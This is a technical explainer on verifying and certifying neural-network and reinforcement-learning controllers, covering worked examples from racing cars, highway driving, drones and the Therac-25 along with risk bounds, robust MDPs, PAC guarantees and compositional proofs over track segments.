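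The same work contains a theorem about the size of the change. Suppose that the model and the real system, given the same random events, never put the car more than a distance Δ apart. The car's distance to the walls in any run can then be at most Δ smaller in reality than in the model. If R stands for the risk, measured as the shortfall in distance, it follows that

R(real) ≤ R(model) + Δ.

The theorem holds for many measures of risk, including the 90 percent figure above, but a useful Δ is hard to find. An engineer can calculate one from limits on how strongly the car, the sensor and the network react to small changes, but these reactions multiply from step to step, so Δ grows with the length of the run. A fixed Δ exists if the controlled system is stable enough for disturbances to die out, but someone has to prove that stability.

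Cleaveland and colleagues estimated Δ by running the dead-ray and learned models side by side 5,000 times. The largest separation for each controller was between 2.6 and 2.9 metres. Adding this to the dead-ray results gives upper bounds of 2.7 to 3.0 metres on the shortfall with the learned laser, but the measured shortfall was at most 12.2 centimetres. The bounds are correct but more than twenty times too large. A refined version treats the separation as random instead of using its maximum. It bounds the average shortfall in the worst tenth of runs at 1.6 to 2.5 metres, compared with measured values of 10 to 18 centimetres. Both versions need paired runs of the two systems, and anyone who has runs of the real system can measure the risk directly.

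### A highway controller that passed its tests

The racing-car controllers crashed after passing verification. A controller for Prebet and colleagues' highway problem failed verification even though it had passed a thousand test runs.

The simulator supplied with the problem differed from its written description in a way that few users would have noticed. In the description, the action "brake" slows the car. In the simulator's default settings, it lowers a target speed by five, and a second controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If a car is moving at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting in which the network controls braking and acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

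They tested this network behind a car that makes an emergency stop, with the network's own brakes set to the weakest strength the description allows. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began with enough room to stop. In training, the cars ahead had followed a standard traffic model that rarely brakes hard, and the network's brakes had always worked at full strength. The verifier, which lists every region of the input space where the network breaks the safety rule, found 14,917 such regions in the two-car case.

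For the second attempt, the team changed the training so that most runs began in states from which a crash was avoidable, and each of the other cars had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at every decision. The team also fixed the braking power at a single value and cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons. The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with braking traffic.

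Verification still returned 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations started from one point in each region produced 8,713 crashes with emergency braking and 4,852 in ordinary traffic. In 40 and 181 of these cases, respectively, the simulated car crashed even when it braked, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused those crashes. With finer steps they disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused in the same situations remained.

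The two test results are compatible. A thousand runs without a crash show, with 99 percent confidence, that the crash risk is below about 0.46 percent for starting states drawn in the same way. The verifier searches for any permitted state in which the network acts unsafely, however rarely random sampling would produce it. The drop from 14,917 regions to 11,059 doesn't measure the improvement, because the second check involved a different network and two to five cars, and a count of regions doesn't measure their size.

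### How large a system the tools can verify

In 2019, Verisig could handle networks of about 250 neurons and roughly 40 of the laser's 1,081 rays. Even the 41-ray proof was incomplete, since 2 of its 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours. No proof succeeded with 61 rays. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time, and the car and the laser took most of the rest. From a given slice, a ray near the corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

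By 2023, the loop that Waite and colleagues verified contained about 730 neurons across the noise model, the denoiser and the controller, but it still had only 21 rays. The proof required 8,236 slices averaging about three hours each, or roughly 24,600 hours of computing, spread over many processor cores. The 2019 proof for the same controller without reflections took about 90 hours, on a different machine and with an earlier version of the tool.

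Waite and colleagues also verified a controller that works from images, for a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. Each image has 600 pixels, but a small generator network produces it from the car's position, so the verifier only has to check images that the generator can produce. The proof covers a range of blur and contrast. It depends on the generator reproducing what the camera sees, which is much easier for a drawn hill than for a street.

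In the 2025 highway study, Prebet and colleagues cut their network to 32 neurons in the hidden layers because the computing time needed to check a network against the invariant grows exponentially with the network's size. Listing all the counterexamples then took 1.9 hours.

None of these proofs comes close to handling a full laser scan or a network that processes real camera images. Neuron counts are only a rough guide to the difficulty of verification, because Ivanov and colleagues found that a large network with smooth responses can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. They also suggested using the track's repeated structure to avoid verifying long runs in one piece. The 2021 modular proof for the racing car builds on this idea.

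### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a controller

So far, each new condition was one that somebody had already encountered or thought of. A more systematic approach is to ask how far the environment can move from the model before the controller fails. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe the environment by a list of parameters δ, with δ₀ as the setting used in training. A controller's tolerance is the largest set of settings in which every possible run meets the specification. Computing this set is intractable for a neural network in a simulator whose equations are unknown, so they search for the nearest setting outside it. The task is to

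minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to: some run under δ violates the specification.

The search has two levels. The outer level proposes settings, and for each one the inner level looks for the run with the smallest margin. If that margin is negative, the setting breaks the controller, and the outer level searches for another such setting closer to δ₀. Both levels use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, varies them at random and repeats.

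Margins alone may not show where to search for violations. In one driving task, the parameters are the strengths of the steering and speed commands. Two settings at about the same distance from δ₀ had worst margins of 0.130 and 0.125, so neither looked much more promising. But the first setting's worst run differed much more from the worst run under δ₀ than the second's did. Zhang and colleagues treat such a difference as a sign that a violation is near and search in that direction. This helped in four of their six simulated benchmarks and gave slightly worse results in the other two.

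Each search used 10,000 simulations (100 settings with 100 runs each), so its running time depends mostly on the speed of the simulator. The method needs no equations and works for a network of any size. A violation proves that the controller does not tolerate that setting, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. In a simulated moon landing, a standard tool searching on a single level found no violations. With the same number of simulations, the two-level search found 74, or 84 with the extra guidance, some of them very close to δ₀.

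The engineer also has to choose which parameters to search. A search over tyre grip and motor strength would never have found the reflections in the hallway, but it could have if it had also included the number of lost rays.

### Computing every environment in which a system stays safe

For systems with finitely many states, the whole set of tolerable changes can be computed. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models the environment as a diagram of states and transitions, without probabilities. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, which represent things the environment was not supposed to do. Missing transitions can be ignored because removing them cannot violate a safety property that held before.

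A single largest safe deviation may not exist, because two extra transitions can each be harmless alone but lead to an accident together. The result is therefore a list of envelopes, each a safe set of extra transitions that cannot be enlarged without losing safety. Any deviation that fits inside one of these envelopes is safe.

The algorithm adds every conceivable transition to the environment and combines the result with the controller and the safety property. Some paths through this combined system lead to a violation. The algorithm finds the different ways to block those paths by removing only added transitions. Each way leaves a candidate envelope, and the algorithm then discards candidates contained in larger ones.

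Meira-Góes and colleagues applied the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. Its X-ray beam is safe only when a turntable has rotated a component called the flattener in front of it. In the intended workflow, a nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and fires the beam. If the nurse always follows this workflow, ordinary verification finds both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, safe.

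The envelopes of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 differ because the Therac-20 also tolerates a nurse who selects electron mode, moves the cursor back up and changes to X-ray. On the Therac-25, the same keystrokes can fire the X-ray beam before the flattener is in place, an error that caused real overdoses. The Therac-20 had a hardware lock that prevented this. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model of the Therac-25 so that its terminal ignores the keyboard until the turntable is in position, its envelopes matched those of the Therac-20.

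This completeness can require a lot of computing time. In the worst case, the number of candidates is 2 raised to the product of the number of environment states, the number of controller states and the number of non-error states in the property. With ten environment states, ten controller states and one non-error state, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Skipping redundant candidates speeds up real cases but leaves the worst case unchanged.

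None of the machines in that work has a learned controller. To apply the method to the hallway car, an engineer would first have to replace the car's continuous position, the laser readings and the network with a finite diagram of everything they can do. The envelopes would be only as informative as that diagram, and a coarse diagram would include crashes that the real car cannot have.

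## Can one policy be proved safe for a whole family of environments?

An engineer can describe a whole family of environments in one model and then look for a single policy that is safe in all of them, rather than start with a finished controller and search for the changes it can tolerate. This works if the model has finitely many states and the engineer can put limits on its probabilities. If the engineer has only samples from the family, a guarantee is still possible, but it leaves out a small fraction of the environments.

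### Planning for the worst allowed probabilities

For an interval MDP, robust value iteration computes the policy that does best when the transition probabilities are always the worst the intervals allow. A state's value is the probability of staying safe that this policy guarantees from that state. The computation works backwards from the end of the run, and at each step it gives each state the highest worst-case value among its actions.

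Suppose the hallway car is about to take a corner, either fast or slowly, and we already know the values for one fewer step. The ranges below are invented.

| Action | Middle of the hallway (value 1) | Close to the wall (value 0.8) | Crash (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Slow | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0 |

Finding an action's worst case takes no search. Each next state starts at its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the worst states first. For "fast", the lower limits add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15. The crash gets 0.09 of this, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.10. The other 0.06 goes to the state close to the wall, which rises to 0.10, and the middle of the hallway stays at 0.80. The value of "fast" is therefore 0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.88. For "slow", the same procedure gives 0.50 × 1 + 0.50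 × 0.8 = 0.90, so the robust policy drives slowly and the new value of the state is 0.90.

An engineer who had planned with best estimates would have chosen "fast" instead. Estimates of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for "fast" give it a value of 0.956, while estimates of 0.60 and 0.40 for "slow" give it a value of 0.92.

Repeating this for every state and every number of remaining steps produces a policy and a lower bound on its safety. The bound holds in every environment whose probabilities lie in the ranges, even if the probabilities change within those ranges during a run. The computation takes little compute because it assumes rectangularity.

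### Learning the ranges from data

If the environment is unknown but the engineer can record runs in it, the ranges can come from those runs. The natural estimate of a transition probability is the number of times an action led from s to s′, divided by the number of times the policy took that action in s. A statistical confidence interval around this estimate gives the range. All the ranges must be right at once, so the permitted chance of error has to cover all the unknown transitions together.

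If a model has 100 unknown transition probabilities and the required confidence is 99.99 percent, the range for each one may be wrong with a probability of at most one in a million. If 30 out of 1,000 attempts ended in a crash, the Wilson score interval (a standard formula for proportions) puts the crash probability between 0.012 and 0.070. With 3,000 crashes in 100,000 attempts, the range shrinks to between 0.027 and 0.033. More data make the ranges narrower and the guaranteed value higher, while the confidence stays the same.

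Robust value iteration on the learned model then gives a PAC guarantee for the one environment that produced the data. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves such a guarantee for models whose states consist of several variables. The policy's true value in every state is at least the value computed from the learned model, with a confidence level that the user sets.

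### A guarantee for environments nobody has visited

The policy will usually run in an environment that supplied no data. The simplest guarantee comes from testing the finished policy in environments drawn at random from the family, as in the 459-hallway test, which established with 99 percent confidence that the risk was below one percent. For 95 percent confidence in the same bound, 300 environments without a failure are enough, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Two failures among the 300 would raise the bound to about 2.1 percent.

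This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the physics, but what it guarantees depends on the definition of "succeeds". If success means one run without a crash, the one percent is an average over environments and runs. The car might then always crash in one building out of a hundred, or crash in one run out of a hundred in every building. If success means that the crash probability in an environment is below some limit, a single run can't show whether the policy succeeds there.

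Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, deal with both kinds of uncertainty. In their main example, a drone has to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle, and the wind differs from day to day. Each setting θ of the wind parameters gives one MDP, and θ follows a distribution that nobody knows. For a policy π, J(π, θ) is the probability of completing the task under θ. The risk attached to a promised level J* is the probability of drawing an environment that falls short of it:

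r(π, J*) = P{ θ : J(π, θ) < J* }.

They drew 600 environments for most of their benchmarks and used half of them for training, to find a policy. For each training environment, they learned an interval MDP from recorded runs. They then merged these MDPs into one by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for every transition, and solved the merged MDP with robust value iteration.

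The other 300 environments served only for verification. For each one, the method recorded new runs, learned a new interval MDP with 99.99 percent confidence, and computed the policy's worst value in it. This gives 300 lower bounds on performance, and the promised level J* is the smallest of them.

The remaining difficulty is that some of the 300 lower bounds may be wrong. The probability that all of them are right is at least 0.9999³⁰⁰, which is only 97 percent, and Schnitzer and colleagues wanted an overall confidence of 99 percent. But the probability that at least 298 are right is above 99.999 percent. Their solution is to write off a few environments as if the policy had failed there. Scenario optimisation, a theory of how well a decision based on random samples holds up on new ones, supplies the bound for a sample with failures. If γ is the chance of error for one environment, 1 − η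 is the overall confidence, and at least K of the N bounds have to be right, the risk bound ε solves

Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) (1 − γ)ⁱ γᴺ⁻ⁱ − (1 − η) = Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ⁻ᴷ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where the first sum starts at i = K and C(N, i) counts the ways to choose i environments out of N. The left side is the chance of error that remains after allowing for wrong lower bounds. The right side is the probability of at most N − K failures if the true risk is ε. Nobody can tell which lower bounds are wrong, so J* has to remain the minimum of all 300.

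Discarding two environments gives a risk of about 2.8 percent, close to the 2.7 percent that Schnitzer and colleagues report. Discarding one would also be enough, and gives 2.2 percent. If the transition probabilities had been known exactly, the bound would have been 1.5 percent, so not knowing them raises it only slightly here.

With 99 percent confidence, at most 2.7 percent of environments give the drone less than a 71 percent chance of reaching the target without a crash. Even in the other environments, its chance of failure may be as high as 29 percent. The method certifies whatever level of performance the policy achieves, and the engineer has to decide whether that level is acceptable.

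Schnitzer and colleagues also tried robust meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy directly on many environments and concentrates on the one where it currently performs worst. The table gives the true worst value over the verification environments, which the algorithm could not use, with the certified value in brackets.

| Benchmark | Measure | Policy from merged intervals | Policy from meta-learning |
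|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | probability of success | 0.711 (0.710) | 0.671 (0.670) |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | probability of success | 0.595 (0.591) | 0.588 (0.583) |
| Exploring vehicle with a faulty radio link | probability of success | 0.785 (0.777) | 0.0002 (0.0002) |
| Betting game | expected coins, starting from 10 | 30.8 (30.7) | 28.5 (28.4) |
| Chain of states | expected steps to the end (fewer is better) | 485 (487) | 127 (128) |

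The certified values are within about one percent of the true ones. In 1,000 new environments per benchmark, the policies fell short of the certified level in 0.2 to 0.6 percent of cases, well within the bound of 2.7 percent. The certificate for the vehicle's meta-learned policy is just as tight as the others, although that policy almost never reaches its goal. On the chain, the merged intervals led to a policy that takes almost four times as long as the meta-learned one. Because the certificate works for any policy, an engineer can train policies in several ways and keep the best one, as long as the comparison uses only training data.

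An engineer can also promise a higher level by ignoring the worst few environments. Dropping the five worst raises the drone's risk bound to 5.2 percent, and dropping ten raises it to 7.5 percent. The measured risks were 2.3 and 5.7 percent, respectively.

All of these environments were simulated, and Schnitzer and colleagues recorded up to a million runs in each. That many runs would be impractical with a real drone, because each new environment means flying on a new day, and the wind would change before the runs were finished. With fewer runs, the ranges are wider and the certified level is lower. The method also assumes that all environments in the family allow the same transitions and differ only in the probabilities of those transitions. If they don't, the engineer can estimate performance directly from complete runs, but without any knowledge of the model this generally works only for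 tasks with a time limit.

### When the same samples choose the policy

The calculation with 300 successes assumed that the policy was fixed before anyone drew the environments. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate policies, each of which fails in two percent of environments, and tests all of them on the same 300 environments. Each candidate has a probability of 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.0023, of passing every test. If the candidates fail independently, the chance that at least one passes all the tests is about 90 percent. The engineer will probably pick a policy that passed every test but has a risk of two percent, although the simple formula would put the risk below one percent.

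If the number of candidate policies is finite, we can divide the permitted chance of error among them. For 1,000 candidates and 300 environments, a perfect record then shows a risk below about 3.2 percent instead of one percent. Training a neural network means choosing from an enormous number of candidates, so this correction would make the bound too loose to be useful. A useful bound has to account for how strongly the final choice depended on the sampled environments.

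Rickard and colleagues do this by counting support samples, which are environments whose removal would change the resulting policy. If only a few of the 200 sampled environments affected the policy, the others can test it almost as if they were new. The algorithm starts with random actions, finds the sampled environment where the current policy does worst, changes the policy slightly to do better there, and repeats. At the end, the environments tied for worst are the support samples. Unlike Schnitzer and colleagues, they assume that the transition probabilities of every sampled environment are known exactly.

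On three versions of a drone task with different winds, the risk bounds were 16, 25 and 44 percent at 99.999 percent confidence, while the measured risks were 7 to 10 percent. At the same confidence, a policy that passed tests in 200 fresh environments would have a bound of 5.6 percent. A separate verification set is therefore better when environments are easy to sample. If each one takes a day in the field, using the whole sample for both training and verification may be worth a looser bound.

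An earlier method by Badings and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the risk that no good policy exists for a new environment, and it computes a separate policy for each setting of the parameters. When Rickard and colleagues compared methods on one drone task, these policies fell below the guaranteed level in 0.3 percent of cases if tested in the wind setting they were computed for, but in 75 percent if tested in a different one.

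### PAC-Bayes control

An older approach measures how far training moved the policy from a starting point. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, brought this idea from the theory of image classifiers to robots with rich sensors and complicated physics. The engineer first fixes a distribution P₀ over policies, before looking at any environment. Training replaces it with another distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the N sampled environments,

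expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( [ D(P‖P₀) + log(2√N / δ) ] / 2N ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖P₀) measures how much P differs from P₀. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the policy adapts to the samples. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so the policy specialises only if the improvement outweighs the added penalty. With 100 environments and 99 percent confidence, the penalty is almost 0.2 even if P equals P₀. With 10,000 environments, this minimum falls to about 0.02.

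The main experiment used a simulated ground vehicle that moves at 2.5 metres per second through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders. A depth sensor measures 20 distances, and the policy steers by a weighted sum of their reciprocals, so nearer obstacles affect the steering more. A run succeeds if the vehicle goes five seconds without a collision. After training the policy in 100 environments, Majumdar and colleagues used a somewhat tighter version of the formula to guarantee an expected success rate of 77.6 percent. In 100,000 new environments, the measured rate was about 92.5 percent.

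Most of the difference came from the small sample. When they chose among only 50 fixed policies, the guarantee was 82.2 percent with 100 environments and 90.4 percent with 10,000, while the measured rate stayed between 91 and 92 percent. They also guaranteed 70.6 percent success for a neural network that grasps unfamiliar objects from depth images. For a small real drone, the guarantee was 88.6 percent, based on 1,000 simulated obstacle fields, and the drone completed 18 of 20 flights. Twenty flights are too few to distinguish a true rate of 70 percent from one of 98 percent.

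These results from 2020 require only a simulator or a robot that can run each training environment, not a list of states or transition probabilities, so they apply to controllers well beyond what interval MDPs can handle. But they guarantee only average success over all environments and over the random choice of policy. Schnitzer and colleagues' later method bounds how many environments fall below a promised level, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

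### Families with a complete list of members

Sampling is unnecessary if the engineer can write down every member of the family. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, study this problem for partially observable MDPs and call such a family a hidden-model POMDP. In their introductory example, an agent must cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can sense only whether its current row contains an obstacle, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy made for one obstacle position does well there but averages at least one hit when the obstacle is in another. With a robust policy that has two memory states, the agent works out the position as it goes and has at most about a 2 percent chance of a hit in any of the three environments.

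One algorithm alternates between verification and learning. A verifier finds the environment in which the current policy does worst, and the algorithm improves the policy there for ten small steps before calling the verifier again. Checking every environment separately would take too long, so the verifier merges transitions that many environments share and checks groups of environments at once. The largest benchmark has about 131,000 environments. The verifier computes the worst-case value over all the environments without sampling, so the result needs no confidence level.

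They also trained policies on ten randomly chosen members of that family and verified them on all 131,000. Training against the worst of the ten reached 91 percent of the guaranteed value that training on the full list achieved. The best rival method reached 64 percent from the same ten.

Each improvement step in this algorithm must process every state, which becomes slow for large models. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace that step with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. They train a recurrent network (one with memory) in simulation, then build a small finite-state controller that imitates it. The verifier evaluates this controller across the whole family, and they add the environment where it performs worst to the training set for the next round.

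On a drone task with 3,200 environments of up to 44,000 states, the new method guaranteed an average worst-case value of 0.59 after an hour, compared with 0.01 for the 2025 algorithm. The older algorithm had to run without memory on this task because its improvement steps required so much computation. On the two smallest models, the older algorithm did slightly better than the new one. Hudák and colleagues also tried picking the training environments at random, a common practice in robotics. On the drone task, training became unstable and the guaranteed value fell well below what worst-case selection achieved.

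The guarantee covers only the small controller, which usually has three to ten memory states, and not the network it imitates. In one large family, the performance gap between the two grew as the network improved. An imitation with continuous memory matched the network, so the loss came from restricting the memory. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the weaker controller. Unlike the sampling methods, both methods also require a complete and correct model of every environment on the list.

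### When deployment differs from the sample

Every bound computed from sampled environments holds only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the environment in use. Three hundred flights in one calm week are not independent samples of the weather, because they all took place in similar conditions. Testing a controller in any number of office buildings gives no guarantee that it will be safe in hospitals.

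Distributionally robust methods loosen this assumption by covering every distribution within a stated distance of the sampled one. Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound this way, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. They trained the ground vehicle mostly among thinner cylinders and tested it among cylinders whose radius was 11 centimetres larger on average, a divergence of about 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent for any change of that size, compared with 93 percent if the bound had not allowed for a change. The measured rate in the new environments was 91.8 percent.

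Suppose a policy fails in 1 percent of the sampled environments. By the same inequality, a change of distribution with a divergence of 0.08 can raise the failure rate to about 7 percent, because the new distribution may put its extra weight on exactly the environments where the policy fails.

In the cylinder experiment, the researchers chose both distributions, so they could calculate the divergence. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate it from data about the place of use, or guess. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes environments that had no chance of appearing in the sample. For example, if the sampled hallways could not have contained reflecting surfaces, no finite limit on the divergence would cover a building that has them. The method therefore covers changes in how common known conditions are, but not new conditions.

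### The environments a guarantee leaves out

Even if the distribution is right, a risk bound of one percent permits up to 100 unsafe buildings among 10,000, without identifying them. Failures also recur in those buildings, because a car that is unsafe in one of them is unsafe there every day, and the safety of the other 9,900 does not protect the people who work there.

Lowering the bound to one in a million would take millions of environments. A simulator that generates environments automatically can supply that many, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's distribution.

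A worst-case guarantee covers every environment in the set, but it makes policies cautious. On the three drone tasks, Rickard and colleagues compared their algorithm with a policy computed from merged intervals. The merged intervals guaranteed success probabilities of 0.065, 0.012 and 0.050, while their algorithm reached 0.195, 0.102 and 0.444 on the same samples. Their algorithm took 16 to 26 hours of computing per task, compared with about four minutes for the merged intervals.

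Part of this caution disappears if the model records which probabilities have a common cause. If tyre grip affects 50 corners in the same way, 1,000 attempts at each corner amount to 50,000 measurements of one parameter. Schnitzer and colleagues pool their data this way whenever two transitions have the same probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) estimates the parameters themselves, so the remaining uncertainty is about the grip rather than each corner separately. This method keeps the PAC guarantee, and in experiments it produced tighter sets and substantially stronger guarantees. But the engineer has to know how the probabilities depend on the parameters, and a wrong formula would invalidate the result.

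Galesloot and colleagues avoid another source of caution by assuming that the environment stays the same throughout a run, so the policy doesn't have to prepare for wind that changes direction at every step. This assumption is false if a battery runs down or tyres wear. The interval model is safer in those cases because its guarantee allows for drift.

Variation in layout remains the hardest case for a single policy. The members of a hidden-model family can have obstacles in different cells of the same grid, but each combination needs its own entry in the list. A track with ten corners, each one of four kinds, has 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible layouts, and each additional corner multiplies that number by four.

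## How can separately verified modules cover layouts never seen before?

An engineer can study the four kinds of corner one at a time instead of analysing a million layouts of a ten-corner track. The engineer then has to prove that the car always leaves one corner in a state from which it can safely take the next. Together, these proofs cover all the layouts, and longer tracks too. Researchers call this approach composition. The policy for each kind of corner is a module, and the states in which one module may hand over control to the next form an interface.

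"Composition" has two other meanings in verification, and neither extends a proof to new environments. One is splitting a network into parts. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes CoVeNN, a tool that replaces one question about a large network with a series of smaller ones, because large networks can exhaust a verifier's memory. CoVeNN computes assumptions that connect the smaller questions, then refines those assumptions until the answers are accurate enough. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers.

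Modular verification can also mean splitting a run into stages. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a learned controller that steers a spacecraft to its destination. The certificate is a function V that is at most β on every starting state and at least α on every unsafe state, where α > β. On any run from a starting state, V falls by at least ε at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. If V cannot drop below some number m, the trip takes at most about (β − m)/ε steps. A single function of this kind is hard to train and verify for a large set of states, so Mandal and colleagues train a series of certificates separately and verify them jointly. If the goal states of one certificate are starting states for the next, the two proofs combine into one that covers both stages. The combined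 proof still applies to only one spacecraft in one environment.

Splitting the environment is more useful here, because the same pieces can return in an order that nobody has analysed.

### Five segments and two conditions

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, built tracks for the simulated racing car from five kinds of segment, all 1.5 metres wide: a straight, left and right 90-degree turns, and left and right 120-degree turns. A straight can be any length above a minimum. The car and its 21 laser distance measurements are the same as in the 2019 hallway experiments.

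Each kind of segment q has an entry region E(q) and an exit region X(q), which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof needs two conditions:

1. From every state in E(q), the car reaches X(q) within a limited time, hits no wall on the way, and does not leave the segment at any state outside X(q).
2. X(q) lies inside E(r) for every kind of segment r that may follow q.

For the second condition, the engineer has to measure positions from the start of the new segment. Crossing the boundary doesn't move the car, so this is only a change of coordinates.

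This is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module's proof assumes that the car starts in the entry region and guarantees that it finishes in the exit region. The second condition ensures that one module's guarantee meets the next one's assumption. Ivanov and colleagues took the idea from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct piece by piece, with a precondition and a postcondition for each piece.

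Safety on every track follows by induction. Let S(n) be the statement that the car has completed n segments without a collision and is now in the entry region of the next one. S(0) is true because every permitted starting state lies in an entry region. If S(n) is true, the car safely reaches the exit region of its current segment by the first condition, and is then in the entry region of the next segment by the second, so S(n + 1) is true. S(n) therefore holds for every n, whatever the order of the segments.

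The same argument proves liveness, since the car always completes the segment it is in. A car that stands still would violate the first condition. The proof also requires that the car can't pass through infinitely many segments in a finite time, which is true because its speed is limited.

Five kinds of segment can form almost ten million different layouts of ten segments. The proof needs only five results about segments and 25 comparisons between regions, and a computer can do the comparisons quickly because the regions are boxes.

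The interface also limits how much errors grow in reachability analysis. At the end of a segment, the tool can discard the computed set and start the next segment from the entry region, which always has the same size, so errors only have to stay small over one segment.

### Finding the regions

The regions are hard to choose by hand. If an entry region is too large, the car may crash from some of its states, and if it is too small, the previous module may not bring the car into it. Ivanov and colleagues used a program to search for suitable boxes by simulating the trained controllers from random states.

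If a run crashes, the program learns that the entry box must exclude the run's starting state. If a run ends safely, the program learns that if the entry box contains the start, the exit box must contain the end. Any state in an exit box must also be in the entry boxes of all the segments that may follow. The program begins with the smallest boxes allowed, enlarges them wherever a run requires it, and then simulates more runs from the new boxes.

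Suppose the entry box contains only the point 78 centimetres from the left wall (the figures are invented). A run from there ends the segment at 80 centimetres. The exit box must then include 80, and so must all five entry boxes, because any segment may come next. A run from 80 ends at 81, so the boxes grow again. If all further runs end between 78 and 81, the program has found its regions. If the controller instead sends the car a little further out each time, the boxes grow until they include a start that led to a crash, and the search fails.

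For a given collection of runs, the algorithm finds the smallest boxes that fit, if any exist. But simulated runs can't show that the boxes are right for every state they contain, so the verifier still has to prove the first condition. For this step, Ivanov and colleagues made the regions slightly larger than those found by the search, to leave room for the excess in the computed sets.

All five segments share one entry region, since any of them may follow any other. The car must be 75 to 83 centimetres from the left wall and within the first 24 centimetres of the segment. Its heading must lie in a range about a third of a degree wide, and its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. The proof therefore covers a car already at top speed, but not one starting from rest.

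The training had to prepare the car for this narrow interface. The reward function rewarded progress and penalised crashes, and it also penalised distance from the middle of the lane so that the car would leave each turn where the next module could take over. Two networks covered all five segments, one trained on the 90-degree right turn and the other on the 120-degree right turn. For left turns, the car mirrors the laser readings and reverses the steering, and on straights it uses the 90-degree controller.

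### Choosing a module without knowing the segment

A car on an unknown track also has to determine which module to use. Ivanov and colleagues trained six more networks for this, which together form the mode predictor. One predicts which kind of segment the car is in. The other five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment, which use the laser readings to predict whether the car has left that segment. At every step, the car runs the exit detector for the currently predicted kind. If it detects an exit, the first network makes a new prediction.

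Some guesses will be wrong. The published coordinates put the inner corner of the 90-degree turn five metres past the start of its segment, and the laser's range is also five metres. A car that has just entered the segment may therefore be unable to tell a turn from a straight.

The proof covers these errors because the first condition applies to the complete controller, including the predictor and all the modules. The verifier also passes each computed set of laser readings through the predictor. If some readings in the set lead to the guess "straight" and others to "sharp right", the verifier follows both possibilities. The proof succeeds only if the car reaches the exit region safely in every case, even when it uses the wrong module for a while, so we don't need to assume anything about the predictor's accuracy.

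The exit detectors help the car recover when the predictor selects the wrong segment. Their training data include the opening stretches of other segments, labelled as exits, so the detector for a wrongly predicted segment should soon signal an exit. In simulated laps, the predictor sometimes selected the wrong segment far from a turn but switched to the right one in time.

The predictor also keeps its last guess until a detector reports an exit. The car carries this guess into the next segment, but the published entry region lists only position, heading and speed. A complete proof has to cover every guess the car could bring with it.

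### What the proof cost

The verifier, Verisig, analysed the entry region of each turn in 1,000 small slices. The last column below is the number of slices multiplied by the average time.

| Segment | Slices | Average hours per slice | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
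| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight, first stretch | 20 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating stretch | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Verification took about 36,500 hours of computing in total, which would be 19 days on the team's 80-core machine if every core was always busy. The neural networks accounted for only about five percent of the time on the turns. As in 2019, most of the rest was spent on rays that might hit either of two walls. Some slices of the 120-degree turns split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. Left and right turns needed separate proofs because the mode predictor does not treat them symmetrically.

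Much of the computing time was needed to handle a delay of a tenth of a second in switching modules. The car can change modules only when it next reads its laser, and by then it may have travelled 24 centimetres into the new segment, so the entry region has to include every position up to that point. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored the delay, each turn needed only 20 slices, and the four turns together took about 208 hours to verify.

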